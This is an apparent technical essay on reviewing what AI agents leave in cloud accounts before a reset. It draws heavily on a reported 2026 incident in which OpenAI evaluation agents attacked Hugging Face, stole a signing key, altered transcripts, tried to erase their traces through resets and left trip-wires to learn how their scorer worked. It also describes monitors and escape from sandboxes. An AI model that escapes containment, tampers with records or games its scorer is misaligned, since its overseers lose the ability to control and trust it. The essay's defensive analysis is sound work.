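The names were still useful for finding more of the agents' activity. Within hours of the first news report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had told his own AI agent to search for odd names and repeated phrases from the published data, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A false or copied name does little harm in such a search, because someone can check each result against other evidence. Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link attempts to hack two public data providers to the same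 group of agents.

### Six doubtful resources

Suppose that, in the invented example, the agent and three colleagues shared one session of the same role during the week of the traffic test. The inventory now contains 26 surviving resources from that week, and the role's name and key don't show who created them. The agent worked on a build server that the colleagues also use.

The reviewer can attribute 20 of the 26 resources, 15 to the agent and five to colleagues. The identifiers of nine, including the user account and its access key, appear in the output of the agent's own creation commands. Four snapshots were created by calls signed with that key, and two servers belong to the autoscaling group that the agent configured. The colleagues' five were created from laptops on the office network, which the agent couldn't reach.

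The remaining six are doubtful.

| Resource | Evidence | Step that can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Created 6 seconds after the agent started a setup script | Save the settings, then remove the rule |
| Results file | In the agent's report, but no log entry | Keep the file |
| Unattached disk | The report mentions a disk but gives no identifier | Keep the disk and label it |
| Server "load-test-b" | Created 90 seconds after the agent started a script | Stop the server |
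| Server "api-staging" | No agent command in the ten minutes before | Leave it running and ask |
| Second access key | Created 100 seconds after the agent started a script | Deactivate the key |

The agent created 18 surviving items in the original example, so three of these six must be its own: the rule, the file and the disk. The reviewer doesn't know that, and could destroy three items that colleagues made by deleting all six, or leave three of the agent's in place by deleting none. The name "load-test-b" is misleading, because a colleague was testing the same website.

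How sure the reviewer should be before deleting an item depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the agent made the item, D the harm from deleting it if it is a colleague's, and L the harm from leaving it if it is the agent's. Deleting does less harm on average when q is greater than D / (D + L).

For a disk that may hold a colleague's only copy of some data, D might be 19 times L, so the reviewer should be more than 95% sure the agent created it before deleting it. For an access key, leaving a stray one active may be the worse mistake. If that is nine times as bad as interrupting a colleague who needs the key, the reviewer should act at any probability above 10%. By the earlier calculation, a match within two minutes of an install script gives a probability of 83%, which is enough to act on the key but not to delete the disk.

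A reviewer can usually disable an item whose owner is unclear instead of deleting or ignoring it. On AWS, a customer can deactivate an access key and reactivate it later, and a stopped server normally keeps its disks, though it loses any data on temporary local storage. If the item belongs to a colleague, that person will usually notice and complain, which settles who owns it. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the item is the agent's, since a colleague may need a key only at the end of the month.

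It also helps to ask the agent about the six before the reset. A question about one disk, with its identifier, is easier to answer accurately than a request for a complete list. The reviewer can require the agent to point to the command that created the disk, then check that command in the transcript. Colleagues may take a day or two to reply, but the reset doesn't have to wait for them if the operator saves the transcript and labels each doubtful item with the run number and a date for deciding what to do with it.

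## A documented reconstruction, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, two companies and a group of outside investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of real agents had done. Unlike in the invented traffic test, there was no correct inventory to check their work against.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server from which they installed software packages, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that reached its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence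 on 20 July that they were its own, and said so publicly the next day.

### What Hugging Face recovered

The agents ran much of the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox. In its technical timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructs about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. It matched these actions to its own platform logs, including those from its API and the machines that process datasets.

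The sandbox logs are weaker evidence than a cloud audit trail because the agents had administrator rights in the sandbox and could have edited them. Where an action also appears in the platform logs, an agent would have had to alter both records to mislead a reviewer. But a reviewer can't use the platform logs to confirm what the agents did to anyone else's systems.

It is also impossible to calculate what share of the agent's actions the 17,600 represent, because there is no count of the actions in the logs that Hugging Face didn't retrieve. The company's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log". The later wording, "some of the agent logs", is more cautious.

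A list of actions also doesn't show what those actions created or changed. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that every destructive cloud call the agent made was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A reviewer who counted attempted deletions as completed ones would have reported damage that never happened.

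Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, had access to the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. The actions alone fit either motive, but many of the agents already believed that their exercises were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use to them.

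### What OpenAI's responders had to work with

OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders who followed up an alert on 27 June found agents in an ExploitGym evaluation using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made the server unavailable, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online the next day, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

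Preserving the storage was a good decision because a rebuild destroys evidence along with anything left behind. According to OpenAI's later event table, agents first wrote a file to the old server on 20 April, more than two months before the first of these alerts. The table also lists two administrator accounts that agents created nine minutes apart on 26 June, but OpenAI's description of the findings on 5 July mentions only one unauthorised user.

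The records were therefore good enough to reveal much of the problem before the attack. More logging wouldn't have fixed the failure OpenAI describes, which is that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see how significant the agents' messages were.

### Two investigations of one event

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles associated with Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

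Responders made the connection through an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Agents had stored files in the account, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they preserved from it. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), a software developer who compiled OpenAI's account of events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

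Matching credentials alone could not prove that the agents were the intruder at Hugging Face, because some of the credentials they used had been exposed on the public internet and an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve either, and all three are very unlikely to have matched by coincidence.

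This match required records from both companies. OpenAI had records of its own agents and the files they stored externally, and Hugging Face had records of the break-in. An operator whose agent damages someone else's system may need that party's logs to discover the damage, and should keep hostnames, account names and key identifiers in a form it can share without revealing the keys.

### One credential, many agents

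Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to reach Artifactory, so the identity in a log entry couldn't show which agent had written a file. Responders who found a suspicious repository would have needed some other record to know which run to stop. OpenAI doesn't report how much this slowed its investigation.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this didn't give each agent its own identity. On 8 July, an agent noted that it could browse the server without signing in.

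The agents named themselves, usually after their exercises, such as PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues found that each name usually belonged to one agent, but the names were easy to misread. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was one of the main coordinators.

The agents had trouble with the names too. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents posted public keys by the end of that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages.

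Once the investigators had a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it by finding the command that posted it. The DSEwiki investigators had no such transcripts.

Matching by time would have been much less reliable, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and tested their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

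### How METR checked its coverage

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two records. The first was a copy of the main message board, an area of Artifactory's cache containing about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these had names starting with "zz", the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of larger files, and together they made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

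OpenAI supplied the transcripts in two batches. It selected the first batch of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method mostly finds agents whose behaviour the searcher already knows to look for. After the investigators noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first batch.

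To test how much was still missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the transcripts contained only slightly over 90% of it.

The two figures differ because the dataset can include an agent without including all of its work. Suppose an agent posted ten messages, but its transcript is missing the part where it posted one of them. All ten count towards the first figure, but only nine count towards the second. An operator who wants to know which runs to stop can rely on the first figure. The second matters more for an inventory, because the missing part may be where the agent created something.

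A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty. If a reviewer finds 92 of the 100 messages, the true share could plausibly be between 85% and 96%.

The check resembles the traffic test's comparison of two lists and shares its weakness. The sampled messages came from the main board, and OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used that board. An agent that never used it would probably be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through the outside storage service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. This was consistent with the investigators' understanding, but they did not examine the estimate carefully.

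The check also measured messages rather than lasting changes. Agents posted tens of thousands of messages but created only a few dozen administrator accounts, so a record could contain 90% of the messages but a much smaller share of the accounts.

### What the resets erased

Many of the gaps came from container resets, which returned an agent's environment to an earlier state. A reset erased recent entries from the transcript and took the agent's memory back to the same point, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board.

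This combination can leave an inventory incomplete. If an agent had created an account on another server just before a reset, the account would still exist, but the agent wouldn't remember it and the transcript wouldn't contain the command. Only the other server's records could reveal it. Comparing the agent's report with its transcript wouldn't help, because both would omit the account.

Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase parts of their transcripts. The investigators saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July, although a successful attempt might have removed its own traces. Agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, as described earlier.

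The copy of the message board was also incomplete. Rebuilding the server on 6 July had erased the messages on the old board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the new board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the systems hosting it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

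### The footprint OpenAI removed

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed or disabled 339 items that its agents had created or used. Most were Artifactory repositories, and the rest were administrator accounts and pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. The table also includes the leftovers for which OpenAI gives no count.

| What the agents left | Number | What responders did |
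|---|---|---|
| Pods | 6 | Terminated them |
| Artifactory repositories used for messages | 311 | Disabled them |
| Administrator accounts | 22 | Removed them |
| Public files in the Organization 1 account | Not given | Preserved and removed them |
| Footholds on worker machines | Not given | Removed known footholds and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised |

The share of messages a reviewer has traced is a poor guide to the share of repositories they have found. If one area of Artifactory carried at least 95% of the messages, most of the 311 repositories probably held very few. A reviewer who followed the traffic could have accounted for nearly all the messages and still left hundreds of repositories in place.

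The counts also leave out other things the agents had created. On 19 July, agents set up public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. These distribute incoming traffic among servers, and could have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Some pods and storage volumes were deleted before the main clean-up, at 17:11 UTC that day according to the event table.

Besides using the list, OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. A rebuild removes undiscovered leftovers inside the rebuilt systems, but it doesn't remove files in an outside account or disable a copied key.

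### The key that outlasted its finders

The day before the clean-up, agents in a separate evaluation found a signing key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone with access to the server could read. These agents ran on a different internal model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Earlier agents had left the key there, along with code for using it. The new agents used both to regain administrator access to the server, and their access later extended to OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service.

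Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had stopped running a week earlier. Their contexts were gone, but a different model benefited from their work through the files they left. Resetting an agent therefore does little good if its successor can read its files. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later group of agents that rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted the system of signed messages.

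OpenAI had rebuilt the server on 6 July, and its event table dates the theft of a signing key to 13 July. OpenAI describes no further search of the server before the alert on 19 July, so the last inventory missed the key material because the agents left it there afterwards, not because someone overlooked it.

The incident shows how much a single missing item can matter. A list of servers, accounts and running processes would have omitted the key, because it was stored as data in a shared cache. Removing every unauthorised administrator account wouldn't have been enough either, since agents with the key could create new administrator credentials. Agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site, so deleting the copy in the cache would not have made it safe. The operator has to replace such a key, and can do so only after learning that someone has taken it.

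### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. They spent six days at its offices, where they could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

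The dates were the most serious restriction for an inventory because they excluded the reuse of the key on 19 July and the clean-up on 20 July. The investigators therefore did not check OpenAI's counts of pods, repositories and accounts. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the published counts come from OpenAI itself. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued that the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and perhaps not the most important part. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes him as saying the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more.

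OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed some figures and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The agreement still allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

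METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

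Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers. The article is mainly about agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with METR and three other assessors, but it also cites the short investigation that followed the July incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, whose report The Indian Express republished, that the earlier collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry".

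The objection is strongest where OpenAI chose the evidence. Investigators have seen the material redacted for readers and can weigh it, but nobody outside the company can weigh a record it never supplied. The coverage check reduces this risk for the main board during one week, but can't eliminate it because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

Some of the later terms are better on redaction. In terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI still decides which staff the assessors can speak to, according to Mother Jones.

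Hugging Face's logs are the main evidence not held or selected by OpenAI. They agree with the transcripts on at least one important point. Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day. But Hugging Face has no records from inside OpenAI's network, so it can't confirm that agents created 22 administrator accounts there, or say whether there was a 23rd.

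## What review before every reset costs, and the case for disposable environments

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing one incident. An operator who wants an inventory before every reset needs a much smaller reconstruction each time, but may need hundreds a day. Each one involves recording, storing and searching events, waiting for late entries, and having someone decide what to do about the results.

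### Pricing one run

Recording is cheap on AWS. According to AWS's price list, the 90-day event history is free, and so is the first copy of management events that a trail delivers to the customer's storage. Further copies cost $2 per 100,000 events. Data events cost $0.10 per 100,000, but an agent usually produces far more of them.

AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events for $0.03 per 100,000, on top of the charge for the events. The summaries show trends, such as how often programs access the data and which actions are most common, so they don't help a reviewer find a particular file.

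For searching events, CloudTrail Lake charges $0.75 per GB loaded, which includes a year's storage, and $0.005 per GB that a search scans. Lake no longer accepts new customers, but in AWS's examples, loading 1 TB of events into CloudWatch, its general log service, costs the same $768 as in Lake.

The table estimates the costs for a hypothetical week-long run with 2,000 management events and a million data events. It assumes that each event is 2 KB, that each search scans 100 GB because the log also contains everyone else's activity, and that a reviewer costs $60 an hour.

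| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Management events, first copy | 2,000 | $0.00 |
| Data events | 1 million | $1.00 |
| A searchable copy for a year | 2 GB | $1.50 |
| Searches | 10 scans of 100 GB | $5.00 |
| Judgement | 7 unreported items at 3 minutes each | $21.00 |

Judgement makes up about three-quarters of the total cost, and its share rises with the number of runs. An operator with 200 resets a day can search the log once for all of them, which cuts the search cost to a few cents per run and raises judgement's share to 89%. The agent would then have to make more than eight million reads and writes for the log to cost as much as the reviewer.

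Waiting for late log entries takes little staff time because nobody has to watch. At 200 resets a day, holding each one for 20 minutes adds up to 67 hours of waiting a day, but only the software sits idle. In the meantime, the operator can save the old instance's context, revoke its credentials and start the next instance.

### Staffing a fleet

At 200 resets a day, with seven unreported resources per reset and three minutes of review per resource, human review takes 70 hours a day. That would fully occupy nearly nine people working eight-hour shifts. If the agents also run at weekends, the operator needs about 12 people working 40-hour weeks.

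The figure of seven unreported resources comes from the invented traffic test, which lasted a week. Agents that run for an hour may leave far fewer. If each leaves one, the total falls from 70 hours a day to 10. But three minutes per resource is enough only when the evidence is clear. If one in ten takes half an hour because the reviewer has to find a colleague and ask, the original total rises from 70 hours a day to 133.

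Some companies already run far larger fleets. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent reset once a day and left seven unreported items, reviewing them would take people 10,500 hours a day, or about 1,300 eight-hour shifts. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the number of agents running at once doesn't show how often they reset, and an agent that only edits code may leave nothing in a cloud account.

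Anthropic relies mostly on software to watch these agents. An online monitor checks every action before it runs. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these each week. Even at an hour per case, reviewing them would take 50 hours a week, less than the hypothetical fleet needs in a day.

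These monitors look for misbehaviour rather than list what an agent created, and an agent that forgets to delete a server may have done nothing suspicious. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists coverage, latency and escalation rate as the measures Anthropic uses to evaluate its monitoring. None of them measures how many problems the monitors miss. The figures are also Anthropic's own, though Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics.

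Faster agents don't make human review faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Inventory review would probably become a bottleneck too, since it also requires someone to decide whether to keep work that an agent did quickly.

### Using AI to review the logs

Another model could do the reviewing. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the July attack. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but its disclosure gives no error rate.

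Wijk and colleagues relied on AI even more heavily. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that they spent about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The researchers say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time without AI.

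The spending was roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 200 resets a day would cost about $61,500, compared with $4,200 for the human reviewers. But the investigators were asking much harder questions than an inventory requires. They searched the full set twelve times for types of behaviour, and they wanted to understand the agents' motives. A model given only the creation calls and the unmatched items has far less text to process.

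The reported errors are more worrying than the cost. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

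Missing items would do more harm in an inventory than invented ones, as they do in an agent's own report. A model that gives too much weight to an agent's explanations might recommend leaving a key active because the agent described it as temporary.

The investigators also had trouble detecting tampering. An early search for deception missed the altered tool calls in the transcripts. A later search designed to find them still missed several cases, including some by PHASEONE10841, the agent that set up the main message board. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysis agents' errors.

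The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were deceiving them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have.

The check for missing transcripts was the closest thing to an accuracy test, because an analysis agent traced the messages to the actions behind them. It found the action for 93 of the 100 sampled messages and a likely author for another six. At least five of the seven failures came from gaps in the transcripts, so the agent did well on a narrow question with a checkable answer. This is weak evidence of how well agents would do open-ended log reviews, and Advani earlier found that models reading conversations barely beat chance at catching false claims of success.

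An operator can avoid many of these errors by giving the model less to do. An ordinary script can follow the credentials, subtract deletions and match identifiers against the inventory, and will do so the same way every time. The model can then explain the items that don't match, citing a log entry or a command for each claim. The operator can plant test resources to measure how often the whole process misses something.

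A model can also mistake a name for an instruction. If an agent named a server "approved-by-security-keep", the model might leave it running.

People still have to read the results when AI does the analysis. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators lacked time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches. Adding more AI reviewers would have given them more to read.

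### Deciding which resets people review

The 70-hour figure assumes some automation, because people look only at resources missing from the agent's report. Checking all 18 surviving items from each run would take 180 hours a day.

*Cloud Agent Damage Audit*, a proposal for testing agents on Azure, describes a simple way to automate the comparison. The tester restores a known environment, takes a snapshot of its resources, gives the agent a task, and takes a second snapshot. Software then counts the protected resources that differ between the two. The proposal concentrates on damage to existing resources, so an operator who wants an inventory of what the agent created would also have to count resources that appear only in the second snapshot. The comparison works best in an environment that nobody else is using, because in a shared account it also picks up colleagues' changes.

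The operator can save more time by letting the script act where a mistake is easy to undo. Of the seven items that the traffic-test agent failed to report, the script could deactivate the access key, label the two snapshots for a later decision, and shut down the two autoscaled servers. It would have to set the autoscaling group's size to zero, because the group would otherwise replace the servers. A person would still have to decide about the user account and the firewall rule, which takes 20 hours a day across the fleet.

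This works only if the script can identify which items belong to the run. If agents and people share a role, the script could deactivate a colleague's key by mistake, and could repeat that mistake 200 times a day. Giving each run its own identity therefore reduces review work and makes attribution easier.

Another option is to review a random sample of runs. Checking the unreported items from 20 of the 200 runs takes seven hours a day. This gives a fair estimate of how much agents leave behind, and agents can't behave better only in the runs that people will check. But nobody checks the unreported items from the other 180 runs. If one run in 1,000 leaves a dangerous key, the fleet produces ten such keys in 50 days, and reviewers find one of them on average.

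The operator can also match the review to the agent's permissions. Suppose ten runs a day can create user accounts or change who has access to what. People check all 18 items from each of these runs, which takes nine hours. They also check the unreported items from ten of the other runs, which takes another three and a half hours. The script handles the remaining 180 runs.

| Policy | What people check | Hours a day | Main weakness |
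|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | All 18 items from every run | 180 | Cost |
| Automatic comparison | 7 unreported items from every run | 70 | Misses items that neither the logs nor the inventory contain |
| Comparison with automatic clean-up | 2 items from every run | 20 | The script may disable something that people need |
| Random sample of 10% | 7 unreported items from 20 runs | 7 | Leaves most of the leftovers in place |
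| Review by permissions | All items from 10 runs, unreported items from 10 more | 12.5 | An agent may gain permissions during the run |

The last policy would have classified all of the agents' runs in the OpenAI incident as low-risk, because it relies on the permissions that OpenAI had issued. Those minimal permissions, meant for installing software packages, were enough to post to the message board, and some agents later gained administrator access to the server. The operator should instead classify each run when it ends, using the permissions of every identity the agent obtained, and review the run in full if the agent tried to obtain more permissions.

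### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost, or r × p × H > C. Here p is the chance that a run leaves something harmful that nobody would otherwise find, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of such items the review catches, and C is the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent can write files to one folder and rent one small server. In half of its runs, it leaves the server on, which costs $10 before someone notices the bill. The expected loss is $5 per run, so a $21 review isn't worth it even if it catches every server. Shutting the server down automatically after a few days would work nearly as well and cost almost nothing.

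An agent that can create access keys is different because a stray key can do so much harm. METR (2026) describes an attacker who found one of its deployed systems and prompted an agent there to reveal the key to a model provider's API. The attacker also added a login key to keep access to the system. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of API credits, which the model developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice because it was used to running large experiments and seeing spurious usage errors.

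That key wasn't one an agent had created and forgotten, so the case shows how much harm a working key can do, but not how often forgotten keys cause harm. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs leave an unreported key, and that misuse of one costs $600,000. If every such key were misused, the expected loss would be $6,000 per run, and the review would easily be worth its cost. If only one key in 1,000 is misused, the expected loss is $6 per run, and the review isn't worth its cost. The review breaks even when about one key in 285 is misused.

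An operator is unlikely to know the misuse rate that precisely, because it depends on what the key can do and where the agent has put copies of it. Someone may soon find a key left in a public file, but a key whose only copy was on a deleted server is nearly harmless.

It is easier to judge whether review is worth its cost for each type of item than for each run. A script that lists the keys created during a run and deactivates them might cost ten cents. It saves money if more than one forgotten key in 60,000 is misused, so the operator should run it at every reset, even for agents whose other leftovers can wait for a weekly check. METR's loss averaged nearly $29,000 a day, so finding a stolen key within a day instead of three weeks would prevent most of the harm.

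A company that could not survive a $600,000 loss should spend more on preventing it than the formula would justify, because the formula uses average losses. The formula also treats each run separately, although leftovers accumulate. In a fleet of 200 such agents, a 1% rate produces two forgotten keys a day, or 730 a year.

### Deleting the whole environment

These policies are all designed for an agent working in an account that will outlast it. To create a disposable environment instead, the harness opens a new cloud account (on Google Cloud, a project) from a template before each run, with logging already on, and gives the agent a role that works only there. When the run ends, the harness copies out the results the operator asked for, revokes the credentials and deletes the account and everything in it.

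The main advantage of a disposable account is that nobody has to find an item to remove it, so gaps in the log don't affect the deletion. In the traffic test, neither the log nor the agent's report listed the two autoscaled servers, but deleting the account would remove them. It would also remove anything a script created without the agent's knowledge and anything the agent deliberately left out of its report. Attribution is also simple because nobody else works in the account.

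Anything people overlook in a disposable account is also deleted with the account, whereas in a shared account it stays until someone decides to delete it. Deleting something by mistake is usually safer than keeping it by mistake, because people complain when a file they need is missing but not when a key has been forgotten. Providers also tend to keep closed accounts and deleted projects recoverable for some weeks, which gives people time to notice what is missing.

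This leaves much less for people to judge. If one item from each of the 200 runs needs approval, and a person spends three minutes on each, review takes 10 hours a day instead of 70.

Tags and expiry dates cover cases where the deletion doesn't happen, such as when the harness crashes. An administrator can refuse any request to create a resource that isn't tagged with a run number and an expiry date, and have a separate program delete whatever has expired. The agent shouldn't choose the date, because it could choose one decades away. A better design gives each environment a short lease, perhaps two hours, which the harness renews while the run continues. If the harness fails, the renewals stop and the environment expires even if nobody notices the failure. Some kinds of resource don't accept tags, so the lease should apply to the whole account.

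Providers limit how many accounts a customer can have, and opening one takes time. At 200 resets a day, an operator may have to keep a pool of accounts and empty each one between runs. This brings back part of the inventory problem, because the cleanup program has to find everything in every region. Emptying a pooled account is still much easier than reviewing a shared one, since the program can delete whatever it finds without working out who made it.

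The operator has to store the logs outside the disposable account, or deleting the account will destroy them too. The logs are still needed because deleting what an agent left behind doesn't show what data the agent read or where it sent copies.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an environment does not remove what an agent stored on services shared with other environments. In the OpenAI incident, deleting every sandbox would have left the messages, code and signing key that agents had stored on the shared Artifactory server. An operator can give each run its own copy of the package cache and delete it afterwards, or make the shared cache read-only for agents. Separate caches require more copying and storage, while a read-only cache works only if the server has no flaw that lets agents write to it anyway.

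According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents also set up automated "trip-wires" that activated when an agent submitted its task and sent information about the scorer back to the message board after the agent had stopped. If a harness deletes the environment an hour after stopping the agent, such a program has an hour to run. The harness should cut off the network and revoke credentials as soon as the agent stops, before it scores the task or copies out the results.

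Many agents are supposed to create things that outlast the reset, such as a company's new website. The agent can build and test the website in a disposable account, then submit the files that describe it. A person reviews the files, and a separate program with its own credentials builds the website in the company's permanent account, so the agent never needs access to that account.

This keeps the permanent account tidy, but approved work can still contain leftovers. For example, a setup script might contain an access key or schedule a job that rents a new server every night. The approver has to read the script to find either one, and three minutes may not be enough. Disposable environments therefore save much less time than the 10-hour figure suggests for agents that mostly build lasting systems, because the approver has to examine what the agent submits instead of what it leaves behind.

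Finally, deleting an account doesn't affect anything the agent created outside it. The free trial at the monitoring firm would still exist, and so would a file the agent had uploaded to a public website or a copy of a key it had sent elsewhere. The operator can prevent most of this by routing all connections through a gateway that allows only approved services, but some tasks require open access to the web.

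Agents may also escape a disposable environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such escapes. Deleting OpenAI's own environments, for example, would not have removed the Modal sandbox that agents used in the Hugging Face attack.

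An operator who uses disposable accounts should therefore still review every connection and credential that crossed the boundary. For most runs, the list of these will be much shorter than a full inventory, and a script can confirm when it is empty. An empty list is reassuring only if the operator has tested the boundary, for instance by trying to reach an outside service from inside a disposable account and checking that the attempt fails or appears in the gateway's log.
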